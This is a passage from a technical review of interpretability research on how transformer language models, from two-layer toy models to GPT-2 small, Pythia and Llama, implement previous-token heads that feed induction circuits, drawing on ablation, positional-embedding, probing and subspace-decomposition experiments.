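In the run with positions only, the score peaks at the previous token. The current token and the token two back come next, with about equal scores, as expected from the symmetry of the cosine. In the run with tokens only, every ordinary token gets about the same average score, but the start token gets a much higher one. The head therefore attends one step back because of position, as expected from the position-position term, and attends to the start token because of that token's embedding.

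When the head receives both token and positional embeddings, each weakens the other's signal. Normalization is a more likely cause than the token embeddings' direct addition to the score, which is on average the same for every ordinary key and so can't flatten the positional peak. Suppose the two embeddings at each position are perpendicular and equally long. Normalizing their sum shrinks the positional part of both the query and the key by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, which halves every positional score difference. A neighbour that received a hundredth as much attention as the previous token would then receive a tenth as much. This would explain how a head that attends almost perfectly with positions alone can give 0.07 to each neighbour in normal use.

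The leakage to the neighbours should do little harm. In "A B C A", it leaves a record of A at A itself and at C with a strength of 0.07, much weaker than the record at B.

Attention on the start token has a different effect because it writes the same vector $w_{start}$ at every position. If its share of the attention is constant, it raises every key's score equally, and the induction head's softmax cancels the increase. The only remaining effect is a weaker record of the actual previous token. But if the share varies from token to token, some records are stronger than others for reasons unrelated to the match.

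### A repeated token at position 0

In the run with positions only, L0H3 attends one position back from every position except position 1, where it doesn't attend to position 0. Farrell then tested whether induction works when the first A is at position 0. With a start token at position 0 and A and B at positions 1 and 2, the model gives B an average probability of 0.055 after the second A. Without the start token, so that A and B are at positions 0 and 1, the probability falls to $7.2 \times 10^{-6}$. That is about 7,600 times lower, and less than the $2 \times 10^{-5}$ that a uniform guess over 50,000 tokens would give each token.

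Once the token embeddings are restored, the previous-token head's average attention from position 1 looks normal again, so Farrell warns against concluding that the head can't attend to position 0 and therefore never records A. The fault could instead lie in the value vector that L0H3 computes at position 0, or in the induction head's queries and keys. Farrell's best guess is that the training data always began with a start token, so the model never had to handle any other token at position 0.

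The comparison also changes two things at once, since it moves A to position 0 and removes the start token. Heads that attend to the start token by default then have to attend elsewhere, which could disrupt the circuit even if the record of A were intact. Either way, the input for an induction test in a model like this should begin with the start token, or the test may show a failure that never occurs in normal use.

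### The look-back-two head

Another first-layer head, L0H0, attends mostly to the token two back. With only positional embeddings, it gives that token about 0.59 of its attention, the previous token 0.28 and the token three back 0.10. The shares around L0H3's peak are much closer to equal. A parabola through the logarithms of L0H0's three values peaks about 1.8 tokens back, so its attention peaks between two token positions. Adding token embeddings blurs the peak so much that the head takes something like a weighted average of the last five tokens. L0H0 resembles the head that Elhage and colleagues' corrected measurement revealed.

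Such a blurred record would be a poor basis for ordinary induction, but it helps the model match longer passages. In *Induction head circuits for longer sequences*, Farrell used sequences such as

$$\text{A X B} \;\ldots\; \text{C X D} \;\ldots\; \text{A X}$$

in which the last token, X, has occurred twice before, once followed by B and once by D. A record of just the previous token can't decide between them, because both B and D come right after an X. The correct answer, B, depends on the A before the last X. Farrell also varied the number of shared tokens between A and B. In this table, the length counts A, B and the shared tokens between them:

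| Length | Probability of B | Probability of D | Mean logit lead of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.064 | 0.001 | 6.13 |
| 3 | 0.065 | 0.013 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 0.052 | 0.044 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.047 | 0.049 | −0.14 |

The model prefers B up to length 5, where A is four tokens before B, but not at length 6, where A is five tokens before B. This cutoff fits the range of the look-back-two head.

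To find out which heads the model uses, Farrell changed the last A to a C, which makes D the right answer, then restored the original activations of one head at a time. At length 3, both the previous-token head and the look-back-two head mattered. At lengths 4 and 5, the look-back-two head mattered most in layer 0, and the previous-token head mattered less.

The change comes after B and D, so the causal mask keeps the keys at those two positions the same in both runs. The test can therefore detect only what the heads contribute from the changed token onwards, mainly the induction head's query. It can't detect the previous-token head's usual role of writing the record into the key, but it does show a second use for these records. At the final X, the previous-token head records that the token before it was A, and the induction head uses this in its query to find an earlier X that also followed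 an A.

A head that averages several tokens should also lose much of their order, because the same matrix writes them all and distance affects only the strength of each record. Farrell tested this with a sequence whose final token had already occurred four times. In two of those occurrences, it followed the same two tokens as at the end of the sequence, but in reverse order, and B came next. In the other two, it followed different tokens. The model predicted B by a margin of 5.61 logits, so the reversed order didn't prevent the match. Farrell doesn't consider this conclusive, but it suggests that the look-back-two head's record is largely unordered.

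### Substituting exact attention

Attention plots can't show whether leakage and attention resting on the start token matter to the model's predictions. A replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, includes a direct test. Olsson and colleagues published it alongside their 2022 paper. Redwood consistently found the induction circuit in two-layer attention-only transformers, often with a single previous-token head in the first layer and a single induction head in the second.

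Scherlis replaced a head's attention with an idealized version and left everything else in the model alone. The result is a share of the damage that removing the head would cause:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{idealized}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Making the previous-token head attend only to the previous token recovered 99% of the difference in loss between removing the head and leaving it intact. For example, if removing the head raised the loss by 0.1, this idealized pattern would raise it by only 0.001. The head's departures from the pattern, including attention to other tokens and dependence on particular words, therefore account for only about 1% of its effect on the loss.

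The idealized pattern for the induction head recovered less, about 65%. Letting the pattern also match on two consecutive tokens recovered another 10%, which fits Farrell's finding that the query, too, uses a record of the previous token.

The 99% figure is strong evidence for the account of where the head attends, but it provides little evidence about what the head writes. The test leaves the trained OV matrix in place, so it can't detect any flaw in the record that is present both before and after the substitution. For example, if the matrix mapped "cat" and "Cat" to the same vector, the induction head would confuse them in both versions of the model, so the loss would stay the same and the score would still be 99%.

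The figure also depends on how the head was removed in the comparison, which Scherlis's comment doesn't specify. A head usually adds some average vector at every position, and later components adapt to it. Setting the head's output to zero removes both that average and the record, so it may raise the loss more than removing the record alone would. The idealized head still supplies most of the average, which makes a high score easier to reach.

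Scherlis separately describes how the previous-token head's OV matrix copies the token's information into a new subspace, and how the induction head's QK matrix maps it back to the usual token embedding. Bietti and colleagues built the same remapping with random weights, while Scherlis describes it in a model trained on text. Scherlis's comment gives no figures for how much the new subspace overlaps with the embeddings or how well it separates tokens.

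Studies that remove previous-token heads have consistently found that induction depends on them. In *Induction in Both Directions*, removing the previous-token head or its next-token counterpart lowered the induction score much more than removing any other first-layer head. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed eight or nine previous-token heads from each of two models with about a billion parameters each. Accuracy on artificial induction sequences fell to zero in both, though it had been only 4% and 1% before.

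### Words that change where the head attends

An average over text can hide large deviations on particular tokens. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes examples in another two-layer model, which has eight heads per layer and no positional information in its values. Its previous-token head attends substantially to the start token when the current token is " Barcelona", and often attends to the current token when that token is a full stop. When the previous token is "a" or "an", the head often attends two tokens back instead.

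The model's tokenizer splits the curly apostrophe in "I’ve" into two tokens, each only part of the character. From "ve", the head skips both and attends to "I". A strict previous-token head would record part of an apostrophe, which would be of little use for finding earlier occurrences of the phrase. Some of the head's deviations from the previous position may therefore make the record more useful, although the post doesn't test this.

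In the same model, the induction heads kept 79% of their effect on the loss when their keys contained only records of the exact previous token. Scherlis's figure was 99%, but this test is harsher because it also removes the current token and all the other first-layer heads from the keys.

### Does induction work equally well for every token?

*How Do Induction Heads Actually Work in Transformers With Finite Capacity?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests whether induction in Nanda's model works about equally well whatever A is. That might be expected if a previous-token head gave each token an equally distinct record. The post argues that the usual account of induction neglects capacity. The position after A has to hold both B and a record of A, and each head can carry only a fraction of the stream's dimensions, so both copies must be compressed. The record of A can be fairly rough because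 it only has to be good enough for a match, but B needs more precision because the model has to output that exact token.

The test sequences have random tokens around an AB pair and end with a second A. For comparison, the post shuffles everything except the final A, so that the same tokens are present but B almost never follows A. Induction strength is the difference in log-odds between the two versions:

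$$S = \ln \frac{P(B \mid \text{ordered})}{1 - P(B \mid \text{ordered})} - \ln \frac{P(B \mid \text{shuffled})}{1 - P(B \mid \text{shuffled})}$$

The shuffled version corrects for any tendency to predict B just because it is common or has already occurred.

The post measured induction strength for each of the first 10,000 tokens in the vocabulary, averaging over 256 sequences with the token as A and another 256 with it as B. Induction strength was fairly high for almost every token, so the circuit isn't limited to a small, easily stored part of the vocabulary. But the strength varied greatly between tokens, and about as much for tokens used as A as for tokens used as B. This was surprising because the capacity argument predicts more variation for B, which needs the more precise copy.

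For the previous-token head, the relevant variation is in the role of A. It may mean that some tokens get weaker or less distinct records than others. But the induction head's query matrix could produce the same variation by responding more strongly to some tokens, even if all the records were equally strong and distinct. Output probabilities can't separate these explanations, so testing the records requires examining the vectors that the previous-token head writes.

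### Building the previous token into the keys

Olsson and colleagues approached the head's function from the opposite direction. They changed the architecture so that a model could do induction without a previous-token head. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at every position with the key just before it:

$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\big)\, k_{j-1}$$

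Here $\alpha$ is a number that each head learns, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The first token's key is unchanged. When $\sigma(\alpha) = 1$, this is an ordinary head, and when it is near 0, each later position's key comes almost entirely from the token before it.

In the "A B C A" example, suppose a query for A scores 12 against the key of an A and 0 against the key of any other token. With $\sigma(\alpha) = 0.1$, the first A scores 1.2 and B scores 10.8, so the head attends to B and can copy it. With $\sigma(\alpha) = 0.5$, both score 6, the same tie that a plain copy produces. A single layer can therefore do induction if one of its heads learns a low enough $\sigma(\alpha)$, and the other heads can keep theirs high.

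Olsson and colleagues estimated how much a model learns from context by measuring how much lower its loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In ordinary models with at least two layers, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Ordinary one-layer models never showed this rise, but one-layer models with smeared keys did. Two-layer models with smeared keys showed it earlier than ordinary two-layer models.

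This is good evidence that the previous-token head contributes information about the previous token to the keys. An attention head in these models has about 200,000 weights, yet supplying that information with one additional number per head was enough to give a single layer the ability that normally requires two. The jump also came earlier in two-layer models, which suggests that learning to supply this information normally delays the circuit's formation. This agrees with Muşat and colleagues' finding that the previous-token part forms last.

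But smearing avoids the two problems that a real previous-token head has to solve. The architecture fixes the offset at one, so the model needs no positional information to find the previous token. It also mixes that token into only the keys, not the values, so the model doesn't have to store a record of it in the residual stream beside the current token's own embedding. The experiment therefore shows why a model benefits from having the previous token in its keys, but not how cleanly an ordinary model stores it. Olsson and colleagues also caution against drawing strong conclusions about large models, where induction heads might be only part of how they learn from context.

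## How larger pretrained models find the previous token

In a two-layer model, the previous-token head is in the first layer, so it can read only the token and positional embeddings. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and its strongest previous-token head, L4H11, is in the fifth. L4H11 can also read what the 48 heads and four MLPs in the earlier layers have added to the residual stream. It therefore doesn't have to work out the previous position from the positional embeddings alone, and experiments by Adam Yedidia in 2023 indicate that it mostly doesn't.

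### A helix of positions

GPT-2 small learns a separate 768-dimensional vector for each of its 1,024 positions. Training could have left these vectors unrelated, like the random ones in Bietti and colleagues' lookup table. Instead, Yedidia found that about 90% of their variance lies in just three dimensions, where successive positions wind along a helix. Eight of the nine GPT-2 models that Yedidia examined have a clear helix; the exception is GPT-2 XL. On a helix, position $i$ has coordinates of roughly

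$$p_i \approx (r\cos\omega i,\ \ r\sin\omega i,\ \ c\,i)$$

Stepping back one position always means turning by $\omega$ and moving by $c$ along the axis, so the same operation works at every position $i$, as it does for sinusoidal embeddings. The bias terms in GPT-2's queries and keys can supply the shift along the axis.

Neighbouring positions lie close together on the helix, which makes them hard to tell apart. If one turn takes 200 positions, so that $\omega \approx 0.031$, and the query points directly at position $i-1$, the positions on either side score only 0.05% less than the target in the two circular coordinates. A small error in the vectors could then shift the peak to one of them.

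### Averaging the positions in groups of ten

To test whether GPT-2 small needs exact positional embeddings, Yedidia replaced each group of ten neighbouring embeddings with their average. All ten positions in a group then have the same embedding, so a head that looked up the previous position could not distinguish among them.

The model's output hardly changed. The model still completed a prompt correctly with over 99% probability, although the answer depended on the order of "orange" and "apple". Performance broke down only when the groups reached about 50 to 100. The attention patterns of the main previous-token heads, L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11, also stayed almost the same with groups of ten. The averaging did affect some heads, including L0H4 and L0H7 in the first layer.

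### Position from the causal mask

The later heads need another source for the order of nearby tokens, and the causal mask can provide one. The first position in a group of ten can attend to only one position with its own embedding, itself, while the tenth can attend to ten. Suppose a first-layer head gives each position in the current group twice as much attention as each position in the previous group, and ignores everything older. The current group's share of the attention rises from one sixth at its first position to two thirds at its tenth. The head writes this changing mixture into the stream, so later layers receive ten different vectors in a regular order.

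Some transformers have no positional encoding and rely on the mask entirely. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, observed that vectors at nearby positions in such models are more similar than vectors far apart, even before training. A head that attends evenly to everything shows why. If the tokens have perpendicular embeddings of equal length, its averages over the first $n$ and the first $m$ tokens, with $n \le m$, have a cosine similarity of

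$$\sqrt{n/m}$$

The average at position 100 has a similarity of 0.995 to the average at position 99, 0.990 to the one at position 98, and 0.71 to the one at position 200. These differences distinguish near positions from far ones, but barely separate the previous token from the one before it.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) also found the mask to be a limited substitute for positional encodings. Small models with sinusoidal or rotary encodings could learn to favour either end of a sequence, but those with only the mask could learn to favour only the beginning. In Yedidia's experiment, the mask only has to supply the order inside each group, because the averaged embeddings still give each position to within ten tokens.

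To test what the earlier layers contribute, Yedidia then kept the original positional embeddings and stopped every fifth position from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3. This disrupted L4H11's attention, so exact positional embeddings are not sufficient for that head. However, the block also stopped those positions from receiving their predecessor's identity directly, so the test can't show whether L4H11 was missing information about position or about the token.

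### Rising scores and a suppressed current token

To find out what the early heads read, Yedidia ran the model on a single token repeated 1,024 times and subtracted the average over all positions from the residual stream. Since every token was the same, the remainder reflects position. At layer 2, it forms another helix in almost the same three-dimensional subspace as the original helix, tilted by 8 to 10 degrees, but the two curves have different shapes. When Yedidia averaged these later position vectors in groups of ten just before L2H2, the head's attention pattern broke down. L2H2 therefore needs fine positional information, but the first two layers can rebuild it from blurred embeddings.

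The head uses this information in three steps:

1. Its query points along the helix, in the direction of travel, rather than at the previous position. Near the current position, the score therefore rises from each token to the next.
2. The causal mask hides all later positions, which leaves the current one with the highest score.
3. The head gives a low score to any token that matches the current one. The current position always matches itself, so its score drops and the previous position comes out highest.

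Pointing along the curve separates neighbours much better than pointing at a position on it. In the circular coordinates, the score is proportional to $\sin\omega(j-i)$, so the gap between neighbours near the current position is about $\omega$. Pointing at the target gives a gap of $1-\cos\omega \approx \omega^2/2$. With 200 positions per turn, the gap from pointing along the curve is 64 times as large. Yedidia suggests that the model needs this margin because other information in the stream leaks into the positional directions.

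For example, suppose the score rises by 1.1 per token, so that each position gets three times as much attention as the one before it, and a match with the current token lowers the score by 4. In a long context, the attention is then as follows:

| Case | Current token | Previous token | Two back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising scores only | 67% | 22% | 7% |
| With suppression of matches | 4% | 64% | 21% |
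| With suppression, and the previous token equals the current one | 10% | 3% | 58% |

The second row is close to what Yedidia measured for L3H3, which gives the previous token about twice as much attention as everything else combined. The third row shows the method's weakness. When a token follows itself, the head suppresses both copies and attends two positions back. Six heads in layers 1 to 3 have the characteristic dip at the current token (L1H0, L2H2, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7). Singh and colleagues' one-head rotary models also suppressed the current token by its content, so this method has emerged in training under two quite different positional schemes.

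### How L4H11 combines earlier signals

L4H11 gives the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as everything else combined. Its raw scores peak one position back, with no dip at the current token. A head can easily detect that a token matches the current one, because each position holds its own token's embedding. To raise the score of the previous token specifically, a head needs information about that token at the current position, and only an earlier head can have put it there.

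Yedidia therefore describes L4H11 as an aggregator of the signals from the six messier heads. Averaging the layer's position vectors in groups of ten just before L4H11, as in the test on L2H2, did minimal damage.

Softmax can turn such rough signals into a sharp pattern. Suppose the earlier heads leave a record at the current position that contains the previous token at a strength of 0.64 and the token two back at 0.21. If L4H11 compares this record with the token at each earlier position and multiplies the result by 20, the previous token scores 12.8 and the one two back scores 4.2. Even with 1,000 unrelated tokens scoring 0, the previous token gets over 99% of the attention. A record of the token alone would also match older copies of it, so the head probably uses approximate position as well. L4H11 has difficulty when the same token appears twice in a row, as expected if it relies on heads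 that fail there.

Li attributes the nearly symmetric QK matrices of GPT-2's strongest previous-token heads to the heads matching neighbouring position vectors, as in a lookup table. Yedidia's averaging tests make that explanation unlikely for L4H11, since blurring those vectors hardly affects the head. A nearly symmetric QK matrix is compatible with a lookup table but doesn't prove that the head uses one.

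### Rerouting the record

L4H11 appears to provide input to GPT-2's induction heads. Li measured how strongly three of them (L5H1, L5H5 and L6H9) K-compose with each head in earlier layers, and L4H11 ranked first for all three.

Yedidia tested what the model does with this connection by changing what L4H11 recorded. In a prompt that asked GPT-2 to repeat a string, the model gave a probability of 99% to "turtle", the correct next token after "ninja". Yedidia then rerouted L4H11's attention so that its record marked "pirate", rather than "turtle", as the token that had followed "ninja", and doubled the head's output. With these changes, the model gave "pirate" 65% and "turtle" 26%.

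The induction account predicts this change in the answer, but the rerouting made little difference without the doubling. Yedidia guesses that later layers also use the early heads' records, which still marked "turtle" correctly. The test therefore shows that L4H11's record can determine the prediction when amplified, but not that it does so alone at its normal strength. The test also used only one prompt.

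### What a first-layer head can use

A two-layer model can't use L4H11's method, because its previous-token head has to be in layer 0, where there are no earlier records to combine and no rebuilt position vectors. The head could still use rising scores and suppression, because the positional and token embeddings are both available at the start.

GPT-2's own first layer shows how much the embeddings can do by themselves. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, split its attention scores into parts using only the weights. GPT-2's queries have a bias, so two terms join the four from the earlier expansion. Leaving out the rescaling by layer normalization, the score is

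$$s_{ij} = (e_{t_i} + p_i)^\top W\,(e_{t_j} + p_j) \;+\; b^\top e_{t_j} \;+\; b^\top p_j$$

where $b$ is the query bias multiplied by the key weights. In the heads that Kamoda and colleagues examine most closely, L0H1 and L0H7, the last term rises almost steadily with the key's position. It provides the same kind of slope as the early previous-token heads use. The position-position term is wavy, but it also favours nearby tokens. After softmax, the two terms together concentrate attention on the nearest tokens, and the waves almost disappear.

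For L0H7, this calculation agrees well with the head's actual attention on web text. The token-token term adds a preference for tokens that form a word with the current one. When the current token is "iens", for example, the highest-scoring token in the vocabulary is " sap", as in "sapiens". L0H1 instead attends mainly to the current position, because its token-token term strongly favours identical tokens. To become a previous-token head, it would have to disfavour them.

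Treating position and token separately makes sense only if the model can separate them after adding their embeddings together. GPT-2 small largely can, because about 30 directions capture most of the positional embeddings, and token embeddings mostly vary very little in those directions, although there is a small overlap with the strongest token directions. Kamoda and colleagues found that the average covariance between positional and token embeddings was 46 times smaller than the average variance of the token embeddings.

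Even with perpendicular embeddings, the matrix $W$ could mix position and token in the scores by mapping a token direction onto a positional one, which would make $e_{t_i}^\top W p_j$ large. But when Kamoda and colleagues removed each term in turn, the two mixed terms affected attention less than the others did. The simple account therefore holds fairly well at the start of GPT-2, but it is less complete in later layers, where the heads read a stream that earlier layers have changed.

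### Previous-token heads in rotary models

A rotary model applies its rotations in every layer, so a head at any depth can select an offset without reading a position from the residual stream. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied heads in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma 7B that attend at fixed offsets of zero to four tokens. They included a head if its attention at that offset averaged at least 0.1 on texts of 6,000 tokens. This is a loose criterion for a previous-token head, but evenly spread attention would average only about 0.0015. One of the heads with an offset of one is in layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B.

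The heads kept their pattern on random tokens. Most retained more than half of their original score, and many scored as high as before or higher, because their queries and keys hardly depend on the token. In each model, a single direction accounted for more than 90% of the squared length of the queries, the keys or both, averaged over these heads. In the first layers of Gemma and Llama, this direction comes from a component that the token embeddings share and the heads' weights pick out. In Qwen, it comes from large biases. Because the queries and keys are nearly constant, the rotations determine most of the score, as in the rotary construction.

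Cheng and colleagues also switched off the rotation for six of Qwen's 64 frequencies at a time, and did the equivalent in the other models. Removing high frequencies lowered the scores most, and removing low ones had the least effect. These results combine all five offsets, so they describe fixed-offset heads in general rather than previous-token heads alone.

Li's interventions are more specific. Besides the head of Pythia-410m, Li removed the sine part of the rotary score from every head of two larger models, one head at a time. The largest effects were these:

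| Model | Head | Rank by previous-token score | Loss on repeated sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | L1H11 | 1st of 384 | 0.56 → 1.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | L14H26 | 2nd of 1,024 | 0.30 → 0.91 |

In both models, the rotary mechanism therefore matters most in one of the two heads where the simple account predicts it should. Removing the sine part from the other heads with high previous-token scores had almost no effect, perhaps because several heads write similar records. The Llama head with the highest score is in layer 0, which Li considers too early to supply the induction heads. Its depth alone doesn't rule out that role, although later layers could obscure a record written so early.

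These tests show that the heads rely on rotation for their direction, whereas L4H11 relies on signals that earlier heads wrote to the residual stream. But the tests leave each head's input unchanged, so they don't rule out a contribution from earlier layers. A head in layer 14, for example, could get its nearly constant query from the embeddings or from something that earlier layers wrote.

Such a head can form abruptly. In each of two smaller Pythia models, Li found that the eventual previous-token head scored 0.37 at step 512 and 0.95 at step 1,000. Induction appeared slightly later, within the same period. This order needn't contradict Muşat and colleagues' finding that the previous-token weight grows last, since an induction head can already have learned something that doesn't show in its attention pattern.

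### Removing the heads from billion-parameter models

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* removed the previous-token heads from three models, and induction accuracy fell to zero in two of them, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B. The third, OLMoE, uses about a billion of its seven billion parameters for each token. The experiment compared each removal with the removal of random heads. The test had 2,000 sequences of random tokens, each with one AB pair and a second A at the end. An answer counted as correct only if the model ranked B above every other token.

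| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 8 | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 9 | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 8 | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

Sampling noise does not explain the first two drops, from 81 correct answers to none in Pythia 1B and from 20 to none in OLMo 1B. Random guessing would be right about 0.01% of the time, because the tokens came from a set of 9,900. In OLMoE, however, removing random heads also caused most of the drop.

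The low starting accuracy still limits what the results can show. Before the removal, Pythia 1B failed on 96% of the sequences and OLMo 1B on 99%, so the test can detect a weaker circuit only in the few cases where the model ranked B first. If B was only narrowly ahead of the other tokens in those cases, even a modest weakening of the circuit could make every answer wrong. Zero accuracy therefore doesn't show that induction has disappeared, or how much of it depended on these heads.

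The random controls are weaker evidence than they look. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports exactly the same control values for another experiment, which removed only three or four induction heads per model. Controls matched to two different sets of heads in number and layer are unlikely to agree to two decimal places in all three models, so the values reported for one of the experiments probably don't belong to it. Accuracy is also unstable in Pythia 1B, where a further test with nine random choices of heads gave accuracies from 0.65% to 36%. Some of these removals made the model several times better at the task.

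An easier task would leave more room for performance to drop. Pythia-410m gets 3.7% of these single-pair sequences right, but its loss of 0.52 on Li's longer repeated sequences means that it typically gives the correct token a probability of about 59%. The low accuracies therefore reflect the difficulty of continuing a single pair of random tokens more than a general inability to do induction. Li's test starts from the higher baseline and changes only the positional part of one head, so it is better evidence that induction in these models uses a previous-token head.

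## Reading the previous token back out of the residual stream

The experiments so far tested whether later heads need a previous-token head's record. They show less about whether some set of directions in the stream holds the previous token and little else. Muşat and colleagues could read the record directly from the weights of their small model because they knew every vector that could enter its stream. Scherlis described a "new subspace" for the record in a two-layer model trained on text, but gave no measurements. In a larger model, researchers first have to find the right directions, and they need a standard for judging whether they have.

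### What counts as a clean reading

Let $P$ be the projection onto a candidate subspace, so that $Px_i$ is the part of the stream at position $i$ that lies in it. The reading is clean if:

1. a decoder can recover the previous token from $Px_i$;
2. the same kind of decoder can't recover the current token from $Px_i$;
3. replacing $Px_i$ with its value from another sequence changes what later heads do, in the way that a different previous token would.

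Dropping any of these allows false positives. The whole stream, for instance, contains the record but also the current token. A subspace might hold only the previous token but not be read by any later head. Swapping a subspace that mixes both tokens will usually change the model's prediction, whichever token was responsible.

Whether the current token can be recovered depends on how powerful the decoder is. Even in 64 dimensions, each pair of current and previous tokens almost certainly produces a different vector, so a powerful enough decoder could recover both tokens from a noiseless stream. A more sensible test uses a linear decoder, which assigns each token a direction and picks the token whose direction best fits the vector.

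Suppose a head writes records of length 1 into 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, and the embeddings also have length 1 and point in random directions. The part of the current token's embedding in those 64 dimensions has length about $\sqrt{64/768} \approx 0.29$. A linear decoder then finds the previous token easily, while the current token typically ranks only about 600th out of 50,000. If the embeddings are twice as long, that part grows to 0.58, and the current token usually ranks first or second. A record in randomly chosen directions therefore avoids strong interference from the current token only if the embeddings aren't much longer than the record. Otherwise, training has to put the record in directions where the embeddings have only small components.

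### How ordinary text misleads a probe

A probe is a small decoder that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to predict some property of the input. Probing for the previous token can give misleading results on ordinary text, because the current token already helps to predict the previous one. For example, the token before " Francisco" is usually " San". A probe can learn this from the current token's embedding alone, so it can appear to have found a record of the previous token when the vector contains none.

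Someone who knows only the current token can do no better than guess its most common predecessor. Over a whole text, this succeeds with probability

$$\sum_b p(b)\,\max_a\, p(a \mid b)$$

where $b$ is the current token and $a$ the previous one. If this guess is right 25% of the time and the probe is right 30% of the time, only the remaining five percentage points are evidence of a record.

One remedy is to use random sequences, as researchers also do for the previous-token score. Neighbouring tokens are then independent, so the baseline falls to one divided by the vocabulary size. But a language model may behave differently on random tokens than on text. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compares the attention of a small model's heads on both kinds of input and finds that the same head is the strongest previous-token head in both cases.

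The other remedy is to keep ordinary text and train a second probe on the current token alone as a baseline. For a head in the first layer, this probe can read the stream just before the head acts, which holds only the current token and perhaps its position. For a head in a later layer, earlier heads may already have written information about neighbouring tokens into the stream, so the baseline probe has to read the original embedding.

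The same correlation also misleads probes for the current token. On ordinary text, a probe can guess " Francisco" from a record that contains only " San", so the record would seem to contain some information about the current token. Random sequences remove this problem too. Interventions can avoid both problems by using two prompts with the same current token but different previous tokens.

### Dividing GPT-2's stream without labels

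Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divided the whole stream into perpendicular subspaces without searching for the previous token, and only afterwards examined what each subspace held.

The method relies on many properties taking only one value at a time. If the previous token is "the", it can't also be "under". Suppose that one property has three possible values, another has two, and the model keeps them in separate subspaces. Dividing the stream into those subspaces gives three clusters of vectors in one part and two in the other. A division that mixes the properties can produce up to six clusters in a single part. The same number of vectors is then spread over more clusters, so each vector's nearest neighbour tends to be farther away.

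Huang and Hahn therefore look for the rotation that brings nearest neighbours as close together as possible. With $h_n$ for the stream vectors, $R$ for the rotation and $(s)$ for a block of the rotated coordinates, they minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\sum_{n}\;\min_{m \neq n}\;\big\lVert (R h_n)^{(s)} - (R h_m)^{(s)} \big\rVert, \qquad R^\top R = I$$

The blocks start with 32 dimensions each. During training, the algorithm merges any two blocks whose mutual information (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) exceeds a threshold. In toy models where Huang and Hahn knew the right answer, the method found it exactly or came close.

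They applied it to GPT-2 small just after layer 4, by which point L4H11 has written its record. It produced 11 subspaces:

| Dimensions | What the subspace mostly holds |
|---|---|
| 128, 128, 96, 96 and 64 | the current token and its immediate context, in varying detail |
| 64 | whether the current token has occurred before |
| 64 | the previous token |
| 32 | position |
| 32 | topic |
| 32 and 32 | unclear |

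To interpret a subspace, Huang and Hahn took the vector at one position, searched about 1.2 million others for ones pointing in nearly the same direction within that subspace, and looked for what the matching texts had in common. At the "a" in "under a different licence", the matches in the previous-token subspace had "under" as the previous token. At "different" they had "a", and at "licence" they had "different". Huang and Hahn describe this subspace as almost excluding the current token.

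The previous-token subspace seems to contain almost nothing about the current token, but this judgement comes from reading examples, so it is less precise than a decoding accuracy would be. Information about earlier tokens also appears elsewhere. One of the 128-dimensional subspaces represented the last word of "for a while" as part of the whole phrase.

Some of the labels hold for only part of the input. The repetition subspace marks repetition when the current token is fairly rare and has occurred before, but otherwise holds the current token. Huang and Hahn suggest that the repetition signal may overwrite a default value, or that their method failed to separate two subspaces. At the "under" in "copyrighted work under", the previous-token subspace seemed to hold both preceding tokens rather than only the last one, and Huang and Hahn had to accept looser matches to find enough examples.

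### Swapping two names

Huang and Hahn also tested the subspaces on a circuit that *Interpretability in the Wild* had already traced in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Previous-token heads record "Mary" at "and", and "John" at "went". At the second "John", induction heads find the matching record at "went". Later heads use this match to avoid repeating "John", which leaves "Mary" as the answer.

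Huang and Hahn ran a second prompt with the first two names in the opposite order. In the original run, they then replaced the stream at "and" and "went" with the stream from the second run, one subspace at a time. The current tokens at those two positions are the same in both prompts, so they can't explain any effect. If a subspace holds the record that the induction heads read, replacing it should make them find "John" at "and" instead of at "went", and the model should shift towards the wrong name.

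Across 1,000 prompts with various names, inserting the previous-token subspace reduced the right name's logit lead over the other name by 3.60 on average, which divides its odds against that name by about 37. The next most influential subspace reduced the lead by only 0.03.

Huang and Hahn summarize such results with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all the subspaces have the same effect and can't exceed $10/11 \approx 0.91$ with 11 subspaces. Their division scored 0.89, while the alternatives, which included random rotations and principal components, scored between 0.33 and 0.66.

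This is the most direct evidence that the record in a pretrained model occupies its own subspace and that later heads use it, but the experiment has two limitations. Huang and Hahn chose the best of 24 combinations of settings based on five circuit tests, including this one, so the method was unsupervised only in how it learned each rotation. The gap between 3.60 and 0.03 is too wide for this choice to explain, though. The test also used only names as previous tokens and kept the current token fixed, so it can't confirm that the current token is absent from the subspace.

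Intervening on a subspace can wrongly suggest that the model uses it to pass on the previous token. Suppose one direction varies with the previous token but no later head reads it, while a second direction affects later heads but normally stays constant. Swapping values along the diagonal between the two carries variation from the first direction into the second, so the output changes even though the model ordinarily uses neither direction to pass on the previous token. A search for directions with a large effect on the output could easily select such a diagonal. Huang and Hahn's training objective depends only on distances between vectors, which makes this less likely.

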